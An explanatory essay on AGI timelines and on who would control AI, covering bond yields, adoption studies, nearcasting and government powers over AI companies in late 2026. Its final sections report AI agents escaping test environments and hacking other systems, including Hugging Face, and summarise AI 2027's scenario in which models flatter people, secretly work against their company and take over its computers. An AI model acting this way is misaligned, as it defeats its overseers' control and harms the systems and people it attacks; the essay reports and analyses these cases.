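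The level of the real rate can't show whether investors see a small probability of transformative AI, because nobody can measure ρ precisely enough. A yield of 2.9% implies no chance of a boom if ρ is 1%, but a chance of about 15% if ρ is zero. A 50% chance of a boom in five years would require a real rate of 5.5% even with ρ at zero, so investors as a group clearly don't think a boom is that likely.

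Comparing short and long bonds avoids part of this problem. In early December, ordinary two-year government bonds yielded 4.86% and ten-year bonds 5.07%, before adjusting for inflation. These yields imply an average of about 5.1% a year over the last eight of the ten years. Investors who expected explosive growth from about 2030 would demand a much higher rate to lend over those years.

Weekly changes in the rate are too noisy to use as a forecast. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). In the table, a rise that large corresponds to investors raising their estimate of the chance of a boom from zero to about 5%. The AI Futures Project announced its much earlier dates in the same week, but bond prices react to a lot of other news.

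### Objections to the interest-rate argument

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth can take different forms. The formula assumes that growth means more of what people already buy, which makes each extra dollar less valuable. But AI might also create things that money can't buy today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. People who expected such things might save more now to afford them, which would push interest rates down.

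Competition for wealth might have the opposite effect. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect their share of future AI labour to depend on how wealthy they are when it arrives. They therefore value wealth for more than what it earns, and in the model one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Actual short-term rates are far lower, so either investors don't expect such competition or the model is wrong about how they would respond.

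Interest rates could also fail to reflect an expectation of AI if investors fear stagnation too, because the chance of a boom and the chance of a long decline pull rates in opposite directions. One of the three economists granted that current rates were compatible with this, but thought a long decline unlikely.

Markets may also be slow to correct a mistake about AGI. A trader who bets on higher rates may have to wait years for a profit, and can't enjoy it if AI kills everyone. This weakens the incentive to bet but doesn't remove it, because the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. Market prices could also reflect the same mistakes that human forecasters make, most of whom have underestimated AI progress since early 2025.

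The argument is therefore better evidence of what investors believe than of when AGI will arrive. It is decent evidence that people with money at stake don't expect explosive economic growth in the next few years. How much others should defer to these investors depends on how much thought the investors have given to AI.

### AI as normal technology

Low interest rates would also make sense if AGI arrived soon but took decades to change the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, exempt from the usual limits on how technology spreads.

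Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products and their adoption. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

In September 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had moved towards their view for that reason might have misunderstood it. A weak model is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but their main claim is about what happens after it improves.

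In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more to how fast society changes. They criticise people who assume superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, among whom they count many AI company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

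Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as an example. An optimist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree with the sceptic about the delay but ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. If people can reduce an obstacle, its present size is a poor guide to how long it will last.

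### Programmers write far more code than they ship

Software is a good test of this view because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

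| Measure | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps also increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The study can't show whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them.

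Demirer and his co-authors attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified example where code and human review matter equally, if AI doubles the amount of code while people review as much as before, output rises by 21%. Even if AI produces unlimited code, output rises by only 26%, a limit that holds only as long as people do the reviewing.

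A study of one company suggests that people can loosen this constraint. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that the firm reached the target in the tenth month. Output per developer rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional changes were larger and included more new features and bug fixes.

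The two results conflict less than they appear to. The firm doubled completed pull requests, which come in the middle of the production process, and the GitHub study also found more than a doubling at that stage. The firm's experience differs at the next bottleneck, review. The load on each human reviewer doubled, but within months of the order automated review covered more changes than people did, so AI was taking over part of that work. The study of the firm didn't measure whether customers received twice as much useful software, and without random assignment the size of AI's effect remains uncertain.

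### Late AGI and late effects

Sceptics often argue both that nobody will build AGI soon and that AGI, whenever someone builds it, will take a long time to change the economy. These claims need different evidence, and a person could accept either one and reject the other.

| Evidence | AGI will be built late | Its effects will come late |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rejected AI agents' research papers | Some support | Little bearing |
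| Software releases rose much less than coding | Weak support | Strong support, for software so far |
| Ten-year real yields are about 3% | Support only if effects would follow quickly | Some support |
| GDP and employment have hardly changed | Little bearing | Some support |
| AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecast | Weak evidence against | Evidence against |

The research papers come from an evaluation that Kapoor's group runs to test whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. If they are right, AI may take longer to automate AI research, so this result is relevant to when AGI will arrive as well as to adoption.

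The lack of an effect on GDP or employment is weaker evidence for a late AGI than it may seem, because many forecasters who correctly expected no effect by now still underestimated how fast AI would improve. Revenue suggests that customers are adopting AI faster than earlier forecasts implied. Todd points out that even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

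Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate combines the two claims. Algorithms and learning speed affect whether AGI exists, while robots and mass production of chips mostly affect how much of the world's work it does.

Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly. Companies need revenue or investment to pay for larger training runs, and they would get less of both if customers found little use for AI. But an AI company can use its best model for its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to change, so AI research could be one of the first fields where adoption stops being a bottleneck.

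### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the timing of AGI's arrival and its adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge work, is less than three years, and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

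He expects a shorter gap mainly because AGI could do much of the work of adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire technicians, secure its network and train its staff. AGI could connect itself to the company's systems, write the missing software and teach employees how to use it. The software firm's automated reviews are a small example, because they relieved some of the pressure that AI had created.

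But that doesn't help with obstacles that more work can't remove. AI could design a clinical trial and analyse its results in a day, but doctors would still have to wait to see what happened to the patients. A regulator can refuse permission however good the application is, and customers may not want another app. Alexander considers regulation a very strong argument, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to the gap lasting more than ten years. But he replies that regulation delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and that success in less regulated jobs would provide evidence to persuade regulators elsewhere.

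AI would also keep improving while companies adopted it. Alexander's median estimate is that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive four years after AGI, while his median for the diffusion gap is ten years. So in most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI exists while people still do most knowledge work.

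## Reasoning from a hypothetical year

Surveys, trends and markets don't single out one date for AGI, but people can still learn something by assuming a date and working out what follows. If they assume AGI arrives in 2033, they can describe 2032, including which companies have the best models, who makes their chips, what the law allows and how worried voters are. They can then ask who, in that year, can decide what developers train the most capable systems to do, who may use those systems and when to stop them.

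The year before AGI matters because whoever has the model weights and the chips when it arrives may gain an advantage that nobody else can take away. The decisions that determine who has them are made earlier.

The assumed year is only a premise, so someone who thinks AGI in 2033 is unlikely can still accept what follows from it, though they will have less reason to act on it. Everything else in the description needs its own support. The milestone also has to be clear, because the year before an AI can automate AI research might look quite ordinary, while the year before an AI can do nearly every office job probably wouldn't.

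### Four meanings of a named year

A predicted year is a claim about when AGI will arrive, such as the median of December 2030 that Kokotajlo gave at the start of 2026. An illustrative year is the setting of a story that its authors find plausible, such as 2027 in *AI 2027*. A predicted year can become an illustrative one. According to the AI Futures Project, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median from late 2022 until early 2025, but it had moved later by the time the scenario came out.

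A target year is the year by which someone intends to achieve something. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met an earlier target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

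A planning year is a date an organisation prepares for, whatever the state of AI turns out to be. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible versions of 2030 so that departments can test their policies against each. It describes them as "not predictions" and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

People who mistake an illustrative year for a prediction think the authors have failed when that year passes. The Irish Examiner's headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* makes Kokotajlo's later forecast sound like the postponement of a scheduled event. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without incident, although an uneventful 2027 would be weak evidence against AGI in 2030.

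A target shows what a company wants and roughly what its staff think they can do. Meeting the research intern target makes the next one more credible, but that one is much harder. Altman said of it, "We may totally fail at this goal."

A target can also be a date to delay until. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The scenario is a proposal, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) point out, so comparing it with *AI 2027* doesn't show that the group moved its forecast 13 years later. While the group was still writing the scenario, Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that it would probably put AGI at roughly 2030 if nobody slowed the work.

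The British government uses 2030 as a planning year, not as a prediction of when AGI will arrive. AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then in only one of the government's five scenarios. That doesn't make the chance one in five, because the government chose the scenarios to be different from each other, not equally likely.

The opposite mistake is to plan only for the predicted year. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. She now expected this "already next year". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes her and considers whether AGI in the near future is plausible and important enough to plan for, even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

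### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky developed a version of the hypothetical year. He wanted to know what people could do to make transformative AI go well, but many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. It was hard to choose between the theories when transformative AI might be decades away. He therefore assumed that it would arrive in a world much like the present one, probably through methods that companies were already using. He called this nearcasting, after "nowcasting", in which a forecaster estimates who would win an election if people voted today.

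Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and nobody can tell much about what happens inside them. It has between six and 24 months to make its system safer before a rival releases a similar one. Karnofsky asked how Magma could reduce the danger and what it should do with a safe system.

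He saw three uses for nearcasting. Its answers give people a starting point, from which they can ask how a later, less familiar world would change those answers. It also focuses on the cases where preparation is most urgent, since the sooner transformative AI arrives, the more the world will resemble today's and the less time people will have to think. And if people repeat the exercise every few years, they can see which conclusions last.

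Anyone repeating this reasoning now would have to change the assumption about waiting. Chinese developers were about seven months behind in August 2026, so a leading American company could count on only the lower end of Karnofsky's range, and only if its American rivals waited too.

If transformative AI is a year away and things are still much like today, the world must be about to change extremely fast. Karnofsky recognised that his assumptions implied this, and he expected the real transition to be less sudden. A nearcast can't provide evidence that the transition will be sudden, because its premises already imply it.

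One reader objected that the name makes nearcasting sound as credible as short-range forecasting. Election and weather forecasters have track records because they soon find out whether they were right, while nobody can check a nearcast until transformative AI arrives. The reader suggested calling it scenario planning. Karnofsky had already conceded that repeating the exercise was not even a "good" way to get feedback, so the two mostly agree about how far to trust the method. But the reader has a point about the name, because someone who sees only the word could easily mistake a nearcast for a forecast.

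Karnofsky also acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, though he doubted the evidence for this was strong. He thought the skill lay in distinguishing robust features of a scenario from fragile ones. A scientist can predict that the world will be warmer in a few decades but not whether it will rain on a particular day next month. In a scenario about AI, the need for huge numbers of chips is probably robust, while the identity of the leading company is not.

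### Random futures and detailed stories

Two years before Karnofsky, Kokotajlo (2020) started from the opposite assumption in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, that the world will have changed by the time AGI arrives. He noticed that almost everyone agrees with this, yet people usually imagine AGI appearing in a world like the present. He listed events that might happen first and would matter for AI, including chip production becoming concentrated in fewer places, much stronger tools for persuasion, a global catastrophe and a sudden ideological shift among the people who build or regulate AI.

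Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal added a button that generates a random future. The user gives each event a probability of happening before AGI, and the program randomly selects which events occur, treating each as independent of the others. When Kokotajlo tried it, the results were so strange that he decided his probabilities were too high.

The program's main weakness is that it ignores connections between events. Suppose a user gives a global catastrophe a 10% chance and a stall in chip progress a 20% chance, but thinks a catastrophe would make a stall 80% likely. Both should happen in 8% of futures, but the program combines them in only 2%. Kokotajlo suggested that users could avoid most of this problem by generating five years at a time and revising the probabilities after each five in light of what happened.

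He used this method to write a story in which random numbers put AGI in 2029. In the story, about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs by 2025, which didn't happen. AI also becomes good at forecasting, which did happen, though a little later than in the story.

Careful writers tend to choose the most likely development at every step, which Lifland points out produces a story that is too normal. Random events help correct this. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more strange events, though he knows that each one would have given critics something to attack.

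Details are also a problem, because each one that might be wrong makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten details and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in *AI 2027*. He also says that one reason for writing it was that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. Added details may therefore make a story more convincing even though they make it less likely.

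The best protection against relying on a scenario that won't happen is to draw conclusions only from what many different scenarios have in common. If a company's control of its model weights matters in twenty randomly generated scenarios, it will probably matter in the real future too, even though none of the twenty will happen.

### What a late date would reveal

After Kokotajlo's random numbers put AGI in 2029, he revised the chances of other events to fit that date. Any hypothetical year requires this step, because the year AGI arrives is evidence about what happened before then. For example, if AGI arrives late, something probably delayed it.

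Suppose someone considers four possible histories. In the first, progress is fast and nothing gets in the way. In the second, AGI turns out to be technically hard. In the third, a war or financial collapse interrupts the work, and in the fourth, governments or companies deliberately hold it back. The table gives each history an illustrative probability and an illustrative chance that it would lead to AGI around 2040. Multiplying the two gives the probability that both happen. These products add up to 12.2%, and dividing each by the total gives the updated probability of each history if AGI arrives around 2040.

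| History | Probability before assuming a date | Chance of AGI around 2040 | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and unimpeded | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Technically hard | 20% | 25% | 5% | 41% |
| War or financial collapse | 10% | 30% | 3% | 25% |
| Deliberate delay | 10% | 30% | 3% | 25% |

The fast history is by far the most likely at first, but it becomes the least likely once AGI is assumed to arrive around 2040. It has only a 2% chance of leading to AGI around then because, if nothing slowed the work, AGI would almost certainly have arrived sooner. Someone who describes 2039 by moving the present race between companies 13 years into the future is therefore describing a history that is unlikely given the assumed date.

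This result depends heavily on the 2% chance that fast and unimpeded progress leads to AGI around 2040. If that chance were 10%, the updated probabilities would be 35%, 29%, 18% and 18%, and the fast history would again be the most likely. So anyone using this argument has to say how long AGI could take even if nothing went wrong. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If someone like Erdil gave 60% to AGI being technically hard and 20% to the fast history, assuming AGI arrives around 2040 would raise the first to 70% and lower the second to 2%.

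An early arrival date is also evidence for the fast history. If that history had a 30% chance of producing AGI around 2028 and each of the others had a 2% chance, assuming AGI arrives around 2028 would raise the probability of the fast history from 60% to 96%. Nearcasting therefore suits early dates but becomes less reliable as the assumed year gets later.

The reason for a delay also affects who has power at the end of it. If a government held AI back until 2040, it must have been able to stop companies from training certain systems, and it may still have that power in 2039. If AGI was just hard to build, it's possible that no one ever gained that power.

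The histories also differ in how suddenly AGI would arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if each improvement in AI is harder to make than the last, AGI will both come later and develop more slowly once AI research is automated. Lifland adds that growth in computing power and research staff will slow a lot in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived. But a deliberate delay doesn't make AGI harder to build. If chip production continued during the delay, developers could have huge numbers of chips ready when it ended, and progress could then be very fast. Kokotajlo calls this a "hardware overhang" in his list.

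### Which years to examine

The usefulness of studying a given year depends on the probability that AGI arrives then, multiplied by how much people could change the outcome by acting now. The most likely year therefore isn't always the most useful one to study. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in one period, and preparation could cut the risk of disaster in that case by three percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.3 points. If another period has a 30% chance but the same preparation would cut the risk by only half a point, the expected reduction is 0.15 points.

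The blog Multiplier applies this to decisions about AI rather than to AGI's arrival. It argues that the most important decisions will be spread over the years before and after the main milestones, and that some have probably already been made. Greenblatt gave the author his estimate of how much of the decisions' importance falls in each period. The author then tripled the weight of the years before 2029 and divided the weight of those after 2036 by three.

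| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

There are two main reasons to give early years more weight. Few people are working on the problem yet, so each person makes more difference. People also know more about the near future, including which companies and political leaders are likely to matter.

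*Multiplier* illustrates the effect with the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Using Greenblatt's shares, a career without the degree covers 60 points of importance. Taking the degree is slightly better, because it loses the first 15 points but multiplies the remaining 45 by 1.4, which gives 63. With the final shares, taking the degree is much worse, giving 60 points compared with 87 without it.

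The multipliers are guesses adapted from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the author says they could be completely wrong. If the years before 2029 are given only 1.5 times the normal weight, their share falls from 44% to 28%, and 2029–2032 becomes the most important period.

Forethought doubts that early dates deserve so much extra weight. In its view, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, a leading American company will almost certainly get there first. If it happens by the end of 2035, China has a substantial chance of being first, and if it happens by the end of 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. A later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem.

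The best year to study also depends on who is studying it and on how good the future would be if people avoided disaster. Forethought estimates that such a future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AGI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, mostly because a sudden transition in 2027 could leave a few people with extreme power. An hour of work on preventing an AI takeover would then have to reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more in the 2027 case to be equally useful. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it takes years to build organisations that can spend large sums well.

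### Hedging without betting everything

Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, gives two reasons in his Forethought essay for taking a broad range of dates seriously. The first is that well-informed people disagree about when it will arrive, so anyone with a narrow range has to think that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to be right. The second is that those people have broad ranges themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves overlapped substantially, and Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach.

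This argument is weaker if some forecasters have better evidence than others. METR's study of Anthropic came out after Ord's essay, and anyone who trusts it should give early dates more probability than he did. But Erdil and Kokotajlo both know about the study and still disagree widely, so a narrow range remains hard to justify.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister who learns that experts can't rule out a late date may plan for one. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others may wait until the date becomes clear, but by then they will probably have time for only the crudest responses.

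He recommends hedging, which means putting more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, universities and charities do too little of this. He worries that specialists in AI risk may do too much, and may in effect be betting on an early date. Some of the most valuable projects, such as founding a research field, take many years to produce results.

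For example, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. *Multiplier*'s weights would reduce the book's value much more, since 44% of their total falls before 2029. Ord accepts that work done now is worth more because so few people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of being late. But he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for all this.

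Even *Multiplier*'s weights don't imply that everyone should prepare for AGI to arrive before 2029, because the first person to work on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. If each doubling of the effort spent preparing for a period brought a gain proportional to that period's weight, the best split of effort would match the weights, with 44% going to the years before 2029 and 56% to later years.

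Some actions are worth taking whenever AGI arrives. The expert panels in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) agreed that such "no-regrets" steps are important, such as improving governments' ability to plan and to follow what AI can do. But for many decisions, the right choice depends on when AGI arrives. The student in *Multiplier*'s example has to spend 2027 either studying or working, and a government that waits for better evidence before regulating AI is in effect assuming it has time.

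## Who would control AI if AGI were a year or two away

If AGI arrives in late 2027 or in 2028, the last year before it has already started or is about to start. Most of the companies, chips and laws that would matter in that year already exist, so who controls AI in December 2026 is a good guide to who would control it then.

Control over AI can be split among several parties. A company may own a model that runs in another company's data centre, and a government may be able to order both to stop. The table divides control into six parts, with a test question for each and the answer for the leading American companies today.

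| Part of control | Test question | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and boards | Who could dismiss the chief executive? | The board, or founders with most of the votes |
| Chips and power | Who could stop a training run tonight? | The developer, or whoever runs the data centre |
| Model weights | Who could run the model without permission? | Only the developer, unless it publishes the weights |
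| Training rules | Who must approve a change in what the model learns to do? | The developer's own managers |
| State authority | Whose orders must the company obey? | Mainly the US government's |
| Obedience | Would the system stop if someone told it to? | Probably, but models have broken out of their limits |

### The companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are some way behind. The founders of Google and Meta hold most of the votes in their companies, so other shareholders can't remove them. The structures of OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to protect a mission as well as profits. A nonprofit oversees OpenAI's business, and in 2023 Anthropic set up a trust whose members own no shares but gained the power to choose most of its board.

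Formal power over a company can be hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He was back within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

OpenAI also has a safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Decoder, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, a power it shares with the full board. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that Altman has left the committee, which made it look more independent. Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever used this power.

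A committee that approves releases has little control over what a company does with a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company with a model that could automate AI research might use it for months without releasing anything for the committee to approve.

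Each company also writes the rules it trains its models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These rules can limit even a powerful customer. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its relationship with the government broke down as a result, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But managers can change such rules, and as Kokotajlo and colleagues point out, a company can't check whether a model has really adopted them. It can only observe that the model seems to follow them so far.

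Companies have less control over their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The owner of a data centre could stop a tenant's training run within minutes, though doing so would probably break a contract. Google competes with Anthropic and is also one of its main suppliers.

### How far behind everyone else is

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to compare the best closed models with models whose weights anyone can download. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

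These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If a leading company uses a model for six weeks before releasing it, a three-month gap is really about four and a half months, which is still short. If the gap doesn't change, by about March 2027 anyone with enough chips will be able to run something as capable as today's best public model, and nobody will be able to recall it. A leading company can therefore keep a given level of ability to itself for only a few months, although it may always be the first to reach the next level.

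Chips are a more lasting advantage. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters and China had 15%, though the database covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total. If the true ratio is also five to one, the United States would produce 2.2 times as much research as China with the same number of human researchers, under Cotra's rule that labour and computing power matter equally. If AIs do the research, more chips also mean more researchers, and the advantage grows to five times. However, the American chips are divided among several companies, while China's government could in principle pool China's.

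### What governments have done

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can restrict access to AI models. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it came from the Commerce Department. The order was based on export control rules, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This is why it could apply to people in Anthropic's own offices.

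The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need ways of checking their users' nationality.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

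As Anthropic described it, the order affected only access. Anthropic kept the weights, and nothing in its account suggests that it had to stop training new models. The government thus showed that it could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, but not that it could stop a training run.

The European Union's powers also depend on what companies sell. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, as Anthropic had in September, the maximum is about $2 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because AI agents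 had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including such tests. If they are right, the Commission has little power over a model that a company uses only internally in California.

Governments can also make requests instead of giving orders. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

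The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They had told the government about the weaknesses promptly and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They defended continuing to test their models' abilities in cryptography, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Whatever the NSA asked for, the companies still seem to be deciding what research to do, while sharing decisions about publication with officials. Almost everyone outside this group could not have had a say, because they didn't know about the findings.

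A government might instead try to control how fast companies automate AI research. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed ways to start, and points out that even with deliberately "paced" automation, AI could improve much faster than it is improving today.

### Legal routes to a takeover

The US government has several ways to gain more control over AI companies without owning them.

| Route | What the government would gain | Position in December 2026 |
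|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Early access to new models | President Trump signed an order in 2026 |
| Export controls | Power over who uses a model | Used against Anthropic in June |
| Shares | Votes and perhaps a board seat | Officials have reportedly discussed it |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for its orders, and a say over scarce supplies | Not used to take over an AI company |
| A new law | Whatever Congress agrees to, within the constitution | No such law |

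Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports on the testing order and the discussions about shares. Altman had suggested that OpenAI could voluntarily give the government some shares.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law usually suggested for a faster takeover. It lets the president make companies put government orders first and allocate materials needed for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report large training runs, but Trump later revoked his order. The Act once allowed the government to requisition property too, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A president could therefore make a better legal case for directing chips to one company than for seizing another.

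Kokotajlo and colleagues, who imagined such a takeover in *AI 2027*, thought it would need the chief executives' cooperation. In their scenario, the president uses the Act to merge the leading American projects. They comment that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the executives resisted, and suggest that the government might win them over by giving them a place in the merged project.

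A merged project would also need protection from its own leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans for responding to stolen weights, military threats and "internal power grabs", as well as board-approved limits on what automated researchers may do.

### Whether the systems obey

All these powers give people less control if the AI doesn't do what they tell it to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack.

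The incident isn't evidence that a model would resist being switched off. But being able to stop a system helps only if someone notices in time that it needs stopping. Noticing becomes harder as companies run more copies of a model, give them longer tasks and use other AIs to watch them.

### Who holds control in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is useful because it describes how each part of control changes hands, even though real progress has been slower than in the story. The leading company, OpenBrain, and its figures are fictional. OpenBrain builds successive models from Agent-1 to Agent-5. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one where OpenBrain keeps racing and one where it slows down.

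| Date in the story | Who decides | Who has the best weights | Does the AI obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | OpenBrain's executives | OpenBrain and, after a theft, China | Mostly |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's executives, with the president's support | OpenBrain | Mostly, but it flatters people |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's executives | OpenBrain, with Agent-4 running its security | No, it secretly works against them |
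| October 2027 | A committee of executives and officials | OpenBrain | No |
| Mid-2028, race ending | The committee in name, Agent-5 in practice | Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computers | No |
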